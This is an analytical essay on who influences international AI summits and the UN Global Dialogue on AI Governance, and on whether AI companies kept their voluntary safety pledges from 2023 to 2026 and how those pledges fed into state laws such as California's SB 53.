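At the 2023 Bletchley summit, 28 countries and the European Union published their declaration on the first day, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025). Diplomats had evidently settled the wording beforehand, so attendees who spoke at the summit were too late to change it. On the second day, a smaller group of leaders met with the heads of leading AI companies and agreed a statement on safety testing. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that civil society had only a limited place at Bletchley.

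The Seoul summit kept the same government guests and much the same format, with the leaders meeting by video. Its main result was a set of safety commitments from companies in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China. Each company could veto its own commitments by refusing to sign, whereas campaigners had no veto because no text in Seoul needed their signatures.

The French organisers of the Paris summit opened the preparations much more widely. They set up a multi-stakeholder steering committee and working groups, and added subjects such as the future of work. This gave civil society a possible way to influence the agenda, but Hickok and colleagues say that the groups' impact varied and that access to the main summit was restricted. Velasco and colleagues, writing before Paris, warn that any such committee can be ineffective if its non-governmental members are only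 token participants.

India went further at its February 2026 summit. The government set up working groups and expert groups, published the working groups' results, and accredited events that outside organisations ran beforehand. It put some civil society sessions on the main programme and let the general public attend. Hickok and colleagues helped organise one side event that drew more than 400 people. But the organisers did not admit civil society on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke, when heads of state and senior executives were present. Hickok and colleagues say the lasting image of the week shows Modi holding hands with chief executives, all of them men and most from large American companies.

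| | Companies | Civil society |
|---|---|---|
| Being present | Met leaders at Bletchley and New Delhi | Few at Bletchley; many more in New Delhi, but not on the leaders' day |
| Speaking | To ministers and leaders directly | Mostly on panels and at side events |
| Shaping the agenda | Could work through the Paris groups or through governments | Could work through the Paris groups, with mixed results |
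| Changing the final text | Agreed their own commitments in Seoul; effect on governments' declarations unknown | No clear route |

Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" in which hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak but still largely exclude it from setting agendas and making decisions. Hickok's group work for organisations that promote this kind of participation, so they have an interest in getting more of it. They also had more access than most, which makes their complaint harder to dismiss as resentment at being left out.

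Hickok and colleagues credit the wider guest lists with helping to bring subjects such as equity and sovereignty into the discussions, but this is difficult to confirm. The Indian government wanted to discuss those subjects anyway, and Hickok and colleagues themselves observe that the White House and American AI companies now use the language of democracy and sovereignty to promote American products. A declaration that mentions sovereignty may please a rights group, a developing country and a cloud provider, so readers cannot tell from the word alone which of them got it included.

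### Who took part in the UN Global Dialogue

The UN Global Dialogue of 6 and 7 July 2026 is better documented. The United Nations' *FAQ* reports over 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, and more than 1,000 organisations. Six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers attended.

Other counts differ, though all of them measure attendance rather than influence. The day after the Dialogue, one of its co-chairs, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. Some counts may include people who came to Geneva for the other technology meetings that week, so the figure of 170 countries that circulated in July is probably a little high.

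Speaking time was much scarcer. According to the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first morning had a two-hour plenary segment for governments, followed by a one-hour segment for everyone. Divided equally, the first segment would have given each delegation 44 seconds, and the second would have given each organisation less than four seconds.

The four thematic sessions gave outsiders more room to take part. They covered AI's opportunities, the divide between rich and poor countries, safety and compatible rules, and human rights. A government and an outside organisation co-chaired each session, so some outsiders had a say in running the discussion. Others could speak if they had registered beforehand. There were also 59 side events around the official programme, with about 100 additional speakers.

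In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions welcomed the Dialogue but said that direct exchange between governments and other participants had been limited, and that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented. They asked the UN to give speakers at least two weeks' notice of changes to a panel, and to find a way for people who could not take the floor to contribute.

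The co-chairs accepted part of this criticism at a meeting on 8 July, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026). Egriselda López of El Salvador acknowledged that Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers. Several organisations said they had had no chance to engage, and some participants described the consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". That day's events drew 180 people, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). Seventy came from civil society and only 19 from governments, so the complaint reached few people from governments.

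### Who set the Dialogue's agenda

The UN received 1,532 written submissions before its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Civil society sent the largest share, and more than half came from Asia and Africa, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026). Formally, this is a very open way to prepare a diplomatic meeting.

But much of the agenda already existed. The General Assembly had listed seven themes in its 2025 resolution, and IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows that the co-chairs proposed grouping them into clusters while the UN was still inviting submissions. The first two clusters in their draft kept nearly the same names in the final programme. A joint submission from an Indian university centre and the Global Network Initiative (CCG and GNI, 2026) noted that the draft had come out after the submission form, and supported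 the proposed clusters.

The United Nations says the clusters reflected feedback from member states. It also says the submissions informed the agenda and the discussions, though this may have been limited to subtopics and questions for speakers. Aneja and Gupta find it unclear how, or how far, the organisers will use the suggestions.

The co-chairs also did not adopt the structure that a technology trade association proposed. In its written submission, CCIA (2026) suggested three groups of themes, placing human rights under safety and capacity-building under opportunities. The co-chairs used four groups and gave human rights and the AI divide a session each. They may have decided this before they read the proposal, so this too is weak evidence of how much influence companies had.

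### Whose priorities reached the summary

Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in their submissions, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions they need to develop, use and govern AI.

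Respondents who chose safety wanted very different things, however. The form asked them to choose up to four of the seven themes, so a trade association and a rights group could tick the same box for opposite reasons. CCIA chose safety because trust helps companies spread AI more widely, and it warned against overly prescriptive rules. CCG and GNI wanted the UN's idea of safety to extend beyond extreme dangers such as nuclear and biological weapons.

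UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of emerging convergence that the co-chairs identified in their summary, published after the Dialogue. The first is that AI holds great promise if people weigh its opportunities against its risks and countries build capacity instead of merely gaining access. The second is the divide in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills, which calls for investment and capacity-building. The third is human rights, with particular attention to protecting children. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and that the UN offers a distinctive place to cooperate.

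So the governments' first choice appears in two of the four areas, and the other groups' first choice has no area to itself. Three of the Dialogue's four thematic sessions have an obvious counterpart in the list. The exception is the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI and on making different countries' rules compatible. Compatibility appears in a phrase about "interoperable approaches", but safe, secure and trustworthy AI appears only indirectly, in the references to risks and to harms to children. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* also identifies capacity, infrastructure, human rights and cooperation as the recurring themes.

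The list records agreement, so a subject that many speakers raised could be left off because they disagreed about what to do. Safety is a likely example, given how much its meaning varied between submissions. The list therefore does not show that the chairs listened only to governments.

### Why a match does not prove influence

The result may match a person's request because that person was persuasive, because the chairs already agreed, or because someone had made the decision earlier. The Dialogue has examples of all these difficulties.

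| Request | Did it match the outcome? | What else could explain this? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments: put capacity-building first | Yes, it appears in two of the four areas | The Assembly had already made it a theme, and other groups wanted it too |
| A technology trade association: no negotiated outcome | Yes, for 2026 | The Assembly had decided this in 2025 |
| More than 500 submissions: continue the process | Yes | The Assembly had already planned a second Dialogue |
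| Civil society coalitions: respect human rights throughout AI's life cycle | Yes, in general terms | Human rights were already a theme |
| Civil society coalitions: precaution, prohibitions and liability | Not among the four areas | The chairs may have seen no agreement on them |

In April 2026, the trade association CCIA asked for a Dialogue without binding frameworks or negotiated outcomes, and the Dialogue ended with a summary that nobody had negotiated. The General Assembly had already chosen that format in August 2025, so the match does not show that CCIA's submission influenced it. If companies influenced the decision, they did so before the Assembly adopted its resolution.

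The same is true of the wish for continuity, which ITU presents as an area of consensus. About a third of the submissions asked for the process to continue after July, but the UN was going to hold another Dialogue in New York regardless.

Specific requests that nobody has already granted are a better test of influence. The five civil society coalitions published theirs on 31 July, before the summary appeared. They asked the chairs to adopt a "precautionary approach" as the baseline for developing and deploying AI. They also asked the chairs to call for prohibitions or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance and harmful social scoring, and for cooperation on how to hold companies liable for harm. The list of converging views included human rights in general but none of these requests.

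This is reasonable evidence that the coalitions had little influence on the points where they asked for the most. It isn't conclusive, because the chairs were reporting where participants agreed and could hardly declare agreement on a ban that many governments oppose. The coalitions also pointed out that a 2024 General Assembly resolution already supported some prohibitions, so if the chairs had included those prohibitions, they might just have been repeating the Assembly.

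A change to the summary would matter only as far as others acted on it. Aneja and Gupta stress that the United States remained outside or on the edge of the Dialogue. A campaigner who got a sentence on liability into the summary would have won something, but not a promise from the US government, which has authority over many of the leading developers.

### The Partnership on AI

A two-day meeting leaves little time to change anyone's mind, but the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded in 2016, has worked on some questions for years. It has more than 120 partners, most of them from civil society. Companies and philanthropic foundations fund it, and public-interest partners pay no dues.

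In *Regulating Reality*, Leibowicz (2025) studied two of the Partnership on AI's projects on synthetic media, which are images, videos and audio generated or significantly altered with AI. In the first, partners helped to oversee the Deepfake Detection Challenge, Facebook's competition for software that recognises such media. In the second, they developed voluntary guidance for organisations that create synthetic media, distribute them or build the tools for making them.

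Eighteen institutions took part in at least one of the two projects, including the BBC, Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok and the human rights organisation WITNESS. Leibowicz reviewed both projects and then interviewed 23 people for an hour each. Thirteen came from the participating institutions: seven from industry, three from the media and three from civil society. The other ten were policymakers in North America and Europe who had not taken part and might be more critical.

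The participants discussed power mostly in terms of money. A civil society participant said the Partnership was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy", but thought it kept just enough distance, because it would lose its reason to exist if it did too much for industry. An industry participant had come to realise "how loud money is" in this field and how it changes priorities. A media participant said that platforms and broadcasters guard every bit of screen space, which makes it hard to agree on a common label for synthetic media.

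The companies did not act as a bloc, and one industry interviewee was surprised by how hard it was to reach even minimal agreement among them.

Several interviewees thought time and trust had helped. They believed people who start talking early and keep talking can move beyond their employers' official positions, and voluntary guidance can then inform later laws. However, one policymaker said companies love voluntary standards because nobody enforces them, and the industry participant who had complained about money said voluntary commitments do not motivate action.

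The interviews are good evidence of how participants experienced the Partnership. They are much weaker evidence of whose views prevailed, because Leibowicz did not trace changes between drafts of the guidance, and names the handling of power as a subject for future research. Leibowicz also works for the Partnership and led both projects, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. Several people declined an interview because of constraints from their employers.

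The study also did not focus on those who had given up on the Partnership. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned in 2020 and said it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. Access Now may be wrong, but interviews with those who stayed are likely to give too favourable a picture.

### Shared sessions

Hickok and colleagues want future summits to use "mingled tracks", in which governments, companies and civil society deliberate in the same sessions. They also want a standard process for collecting and combining outside contributions, a transparent way to choose hosts, and a body to provide continuity between summits.

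Shared sessions would let a campaigner or an independent engineer challenge a company's claim while ministers are still deciding. They would also make exclusions like the one in New Delhi much harder to justify.

People would likely speak less candidly in a shared session. Some governments would probably settle the difficult points elsewhere, as they did in the talks on the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The shared session could then become an ordinary panel discussion with better-known speakers.

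Companies might also gain more from the change than campaigners. In its submission on the Dialogue, CCIA asked for a very similar arrangement, in which industry, governments, academia and civil society would be "on equal footing" and could contribute to the agenda and join small working discussions. IHRB, a human rights institute, asked in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* for excluded groups to "shape outcomes, not merely observe them". Both organisations want more than a chance to speak, but a charity with three employees cannot send a specialist to every small session, as a large company can. People who already object to giving companies the same status as states would like this reform least.

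### A core group with companies as observers

Velasco and colleagues propose almost the opposite, with a core track on advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as the most powerful existing ones, and a broader track on using AI in the public interest. Countries would qualify for the core track by criteria such as their AI capabilities, pool of experts, regulations and authority over leading developers. The leading AI companies would join them, as observers if membership were limited to countries.

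The core countries would set their own agenda and choose hosts from among themselves two years ahead. A small semi-permanent staff would keep records and support the hosts, and officials would meet between the annual summits to check progress on earlier commitments. The host would invite a wider range of countries to the second track and set its agenda.

A small group's advantage is that it can agree on something definite. The group would include both the United States and China, could react quickly to new developments, and would not have to start again each year with a new host's interests. As observers, companies could share their knowledge without having a vote. The existing summits have some of these strengths, but they depend heavily on each host's energy.

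Most of the losses fall on countries left out of the group. Velasco and colleagues suggest 15 countries and the European Union as possible members, and none of the 15 is in Africa or Latin America. Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all attended Bletchley, so with these members the reform would drop two regions that were represented at the start of the series. Velasco and colleagues accept that a selective group may look elitist, but argue that countries with fewer resources already have a place in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly.

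Civil society would have even less influence. It could contribute to the broader track, but the proposal recommends concentrating political declarations on the core track. Campaigners would therefore speak mainly in the track where governments decide least, while companies could observe the negotiations that concern them. Observers cannot vote, but they can hear each delegation's concerns and call a ministry that evening to suggest a compromise. Two of the proposal's 30 authors work for Google DeepMind, which would presumably be one of the observers. Most of the others come from universities and research institutes, and not all of them endorse every recommendation.

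A host could reduce this imbalance by admitting a few civil society observers to the core track on the same terms as the companies. Governments might object that this would make leaks from confidential talks more likely, but companies can leak too, and their competitors would like to know what was said.

Swiss officials seem closer to the idea of shared sessions. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports a speech at the Dialogue by Albert Rösti, a government minister. Two days later, a Swiss foreign ministry adviser said preparations for the 2027 summit would involve outside groups from the outset and draw on existing networks. Early involvement would give these groups a better chance to affect the agenda than a late invitation to a panel. The adviser's statement leaves open who will see any draft declaration.

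### Evidence that would settle the question

Organisers could answer much of the question by publishing each draft of a text, the amendments participants proposed, and their reasons for accepting or rejecting them. The organisers of the NETmundial conference put their draft online for public comment in 2014, and the Internet Engineering Task Force already publishes successive drafts of its standards.

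Suppose a first draft includes a recommendation that developers be liable for serious harm. A trade association asks the chairs to delete the recommendation, a rights group asks them to extend it to companies that use the models, and a government asks them to add a paragraph on computing power. If the second draft omits the recommendation and includes the paragraph, readers know that the trade association and the government got what they asked for, but they still need to check whether anyone else wanted the same changes. An amendment is better evidence of a participant's influence if that participant proposed it first, no powerful government already supported it, and it left somebody worse off. Adding the word "inclusive" to a preamble, for example, meets none of these conditions.

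Drafts would not show influence that came before the first version, so researchers would also need records of whom ministers and negotiators met, and interviews with the people who wrote that version.

Part of this work could begin now, because the UN has published the submissions to the first Dialogue and the co-chairs' draft note on its themes is also public. Researchers could look for distinctive proposals in the submissions that are absent from the earlier note and the Assembly's resolution, then check whether they appear in the final programme or the summary.

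The next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, should provide a better test of participants' influence, because states will try to agree on common understandings instead of leaving everything to a chairs' summary. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, who became co-chairs in October 2026, could ask participants to submit amendments in writing and publish them beside each draft. If they release only the finished text, outsiders will again have to infer influence from similarities between that text and what participants proposed.

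## Do companies keep the pledges they make at summits?

The companies that signed commitments in Seoul in May 2024 did so voluntarily. They promised to publish a document by a deadline, so outsiders can check whether they did.

### How a voluntary pledge works in theory

No court or regulator enforces a voluntary commitment, so compliance depends on reputation. A company makes a promise in public, ideally in front of ministers, and journalists, researchers and campaigners then check whether the company kept it. If it didn't, customers, employees and governments trust it less, and a company that expects this has a reason to comply.

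A vague enough pledge is hard to break, and outsiders cannot check a pledge if the company publishes nothing about its progress. A company may also decide that it would rather accept a few critical articles than comply.

Governments use pledges partly because they are flexible. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies can try different ways of meeting a pledge, and that one pledge can cover countries with different legal systems. The paper also warns that a public commitment can make a company appear to be acting when it has changed nothing.

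AI companies seem to care somewhat about outside checks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, grades them on safety and sends them a survey. The companies showed little interest at first, but five of the nine graded in 2026 answered, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). However, answering a survey takes little effort, and it would mean more if a company gave something up to keep a pledge.

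### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that officials added their names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began.

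According to the text reproduced in AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, the companies agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, setting out how they would test for and limit severe risks from their models. They would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, describe the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard was sufficient.

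One threshold in Anthropic's policy is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The company tests models for this ability before releasing them. If a model has it, the company must add protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security around the model's weights. If the protections are too weak, the company must hold the model back, which is the only one of these steps likely to cost it a lot of money.

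The text also lets companies change their approaches, which "may evolve", provided they explain the changes publicly. Companies may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit to society justifies, but they should still share these details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. These exceptions are reasonable, but they make it harder to show that a company has broken its pledge.

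### Who published a safety framework

Many companies were late. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the original 16 companies that February and found that most, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the pledge.

More companies then published safety frameworks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared three in August 2024. By December 2025, its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

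The Seoul summit probably helped persuade companies to publish safety frameworks. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025, the year they were due. But METR had proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, so the summit spread an existing practice.

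Eight of the 20 signatories were missing from METR's list of 12. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had released a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as failures, and notes that they include all three Chinese signatories.

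The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework nearly 16 months after the deadline. The index did not cover the other four companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed the pledge.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models, even though those customers can build in the safety controls they need. That may explain a low grade, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the document it promised. Mistral may have written one and given it only to an EU office, as companies do with their frameworks under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Mistral has signed.

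Mistral does not seem to have lost much standing at the summits. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a keynote speech at the next summit, a year after the deadline (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Hosts can refuse to invite a company that breaks its pledge, but this host evidently chose not to.

### What the frameworks contain

Publishing a framework fulfils only part of the pledge, which also specifies what the framework should contain. METR recorded which elements each of the 12 frameworks contained in December 2025.

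| Element | Frameworks that include it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for stopping deployment | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for stopping development | 8 of 12 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Security for model weights | 11 of 12 | Naver |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

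The first three elements are the core of what the companies promised in Seoul. Only six of the 20 signatories had published policies containing all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

METR counted whether an element was present, which is a poor measure of how strong it was. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure strength as well, and it describes the case of xAI, which counts as having thresholds. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. The company's Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber abilities.

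Stelling's group worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. The headings counted equally, but the criteria within them had different weights. A researcher scored each company on each criterion from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, for an exemplary commitment. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". Two other researchers reviewed the scores for consistency.

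Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. OpenAI scored 33 percent. Most companies could improve a great deal by copying each other, since a company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 54 percent.

All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept. Many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and most did not mention an executive responsible for risk.

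These scores compare companies with what a nuclear plant or an airline might do, a standard nobody promised to meet in Seoul, so a company could score 20 percent and still have kept its pledge. The study also relies on judgment, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The study's most useful finding may be that the wording often makes it impossible to tell whether a company has kept a commitment.

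### The retreat from promises to pause

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some had made a pause depend on what their competitors did. The four are among six companies whose frameworks had covered the whole Seoul promise. The institute did not grade the other two, G42 and Microsoft, in its index.

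The institute has long called for tougher action on AI, and Axios points out that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. That is a good reason to treat the letter grades with care, but it matters less here because anyone can compare the versions of the companies' public policies.

METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, with four from September 2023 to May 2025, four from February to May 2026, and one after that. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes this fast, but Stelling and colleagues warn that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a weaker promise.

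The companies defend the change by arguing that if one careful developer stops while its rivals continue, the world may be no safer and that developer will have less influence. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they support the option of a pause, but only if several leading companies, including Chinese ones, stop on terms that others can verify. The argument is serious, but it applied equally in May 2024, when the companies promised, without any condition about competitors, not to release a model they could not make safe.

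The Seoul text allows "approaches" to evolve, so the companies can say they have stayed within it. But making a promise depend on what rivals do changes the promise, and removes the part that would have been hardest to keep.

### The pledges to the White House

The best comparison is an older set of eight commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. These covered subjects including testing, security and watermarks for AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

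Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on wording in the text. They looked for documents the companies published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies. They agreed on 76 percent of the answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, although Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect that the pledges fitted the first group's existing business better. If so, a high score may not mean that a company changed its behaviour.

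Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Elsewhere the study gives this average as 23 percent, because the software company Palantir has full marks in one place and zero in another. The next lowest average, 34 percent, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

The highest average was 92 percent, for watermarks and other ways of showing where content came from. This average is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically. The other eight averaged 84 percent. Six of those eight helped run an industry coalition on the same subject, so they had reasons besides the pledge to do the work.

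### What public evidence misses

The White House study counts only what companies published, but only one of the eight pledges, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A company that tested its models thoroughly but did not publish the results would score zero for testing.

The gap between what companies do and what they disclose is probably widest on security. A developer that describes how it restricts access to its model weights or looks for spies among its staff may help people steal the weights. It may also be unable to disclose some facts because it shares them in confidence with a government or another company. A score of 17 percent therefore shows that companies disclosed very little about security, but it doesn't show how well they protected their models.

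Secrecy does not explain all of the silence, though. For each of the three security questions, at least one company had published a document that met it. Anthropic, for example, had mentioned a programme for detecting insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft had described secure research environments. The other companies could presumably have disclosed as much without helping a thief.

Outsiders also struggle to check whether companies keep newer commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to tell each other about threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that members had shared such information. The Future of Life Institute notes that the forum did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident they had covered.

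Public evidence can also make companies look better than they are. Wang's group gave a company credit for a helpful step even if it was doing something contradictory elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute describes Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, but relies on Anthropic's own answer to the survey. Stelling and colleagues cite Grok 4, which xAI released without the usual report on a model's tests and limits, although xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

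### Pledges made at private gatherings

Companies made the Seoul and White House pledges at government-hosted events or at a government's request. A similar pledge came out of the 2024 Munich Security Conference, a private forum where political leaders and defence officials meet each February. Twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections, and more joined later.

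The accord covered convincing fake audio, video and images of candidates or election officials, and false information about how to vote. The companies made eight commitments, including developing tools to identify such content, trying to detect it on their platforms, and telling the public about their policies, but they did not promise to remove it.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed the accord in early 2025 and found that companies had reported some relevant work. But without mandatory reporting or independent checks, it found, the public could not tell how far they had kept their promises. Several signatories were already working on labels for AI-generated content, so it is hard to say what the accord added.

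The newest set of pledges also involved a private convener. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (4 December 2026). The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that holds conferences on relations with the United States, drafted the principles after King Charles III invited the parties to a meeting in Scotland. Negotiations took two months. All five companies had already accepted the Seoul commitments, four at the summit and Nvidia afterwards.

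### What changed in New Delhi

At the February 2026 summit, companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They pledged to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their AI systems, so that officials can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity, and to do more to test their models in languages and cultures that developers have tended to neglect. TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists the signatories as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian firms.

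Neither commitment sets a safety limit, so a company could keep both and still release a model that it would have had to hold back under the Seoul text.

| Pledge | Main promise | Limit on releasing a dangerous model | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Testing, security, watermarks and public reports | None | What companies choose to publish |
| Munich, 2024 | Detect and respond to deceptive election content | None | Mostly companies' own statements |
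| Seoul, 2024 | A published framework with thresholds | Yes, set by each company | Whether a framework exists and what it contains |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Usage data and multilingual testing | None | Whether companies publish the data |

The New Delhi commitments may still be useful. Multilingual tests could find safety problems such as a model that refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Hindi, and labour ministries need the usage data. But the data pledge requires little new work from some signatories, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both already published studies of how people use their products in 2025. Good compliance with the New Delhi commitments would therefore reveal less about the value of pledges than good compliance with the Seoul commitments.

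Reactions differed among people who worry about AI safety. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Nolan that any commitments were a good sign, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people had urgently discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that the official outcome did not include these subjects.

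The change of subject also suits companies that found the Seoul promise difficult to keep. If the summits had a permanent staff, they might have opened the New Delhi meeting by asking which companies still hadn't published the frameworks they promised.

### From pledge to statute

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the Seoul pledges in 2024 but said formal regulation would have to back them up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Two American states have since backed them up with regulation.

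California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, as METR quotes it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.

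Both laws set deadlines for reporting accidents, which the Seoul text does not. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if people are in imminent danger. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body.

Like the Seoul pledge, the laws call for a published framework with thresholds, and this similarity is the main evidence that the pledge influenced them. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature noted that publishing frameworks was already an industry practice among major developers, but that their reporting was not consistent enough. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it would formalise what leading companies already did. Lawmakers could point to a dozen existing frameworks if anyone objected that the requirement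 was impractical.

But California would probably have tried to regulate without the Seoul summit. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the summit. It too would have required developers to write safety protocols, but the governor vetoed it that September. The summit may still have made SB 53 easier to pass by increasing the number of companies that had safety protocols to publish.

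### Do pledges delay or weaken laws?

Some critics think pledges delay legislation, because a company can tell lawmakers that it is already dealing with the problem. The White House commitments may seem to support this view, since the companies were to follow them until regulation covered the same issues. Three years later, Axios described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had a durable alternative. However, the US Congress has many other reasons for passing few technology laws, including party divisions and fear of falling behind China.

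California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, 16 months after the Seoul summit, which does not suggest a long delay. He said he vetoed the earlier bill because it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and voluntary pledges were not his main objection. Pledges and laws now exist side by side, since the White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary.

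It seems more likely that pledges have made the laws weaker. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required yearly outside audits. SB 53 has neither provision. It requires a company to describe its approach and follow it, which is close to what the leading companies were already doing. If lawmakers start from existing practice, a modest standard that companies volunteer early may become the basis for a modest law. The veto probably explains more of the change, though, because Wiener needed a bill that the governor would sign.

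SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less, because they risk a fine if they write a strict framework and break it, but have little to fear if they write "as appropriate" throughout. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

If regulators enforce only a company's compliance document, the company can still revise its more demanding voluntary promises whenever it likes. In December 2025, just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework covering its duties under that law and the EU's AI Act. It kept its separate voluntary policy, which Stelling's group thought was more comprehensive. Two months later, Anthropic weakened the voluntary policy's commitment to pause.

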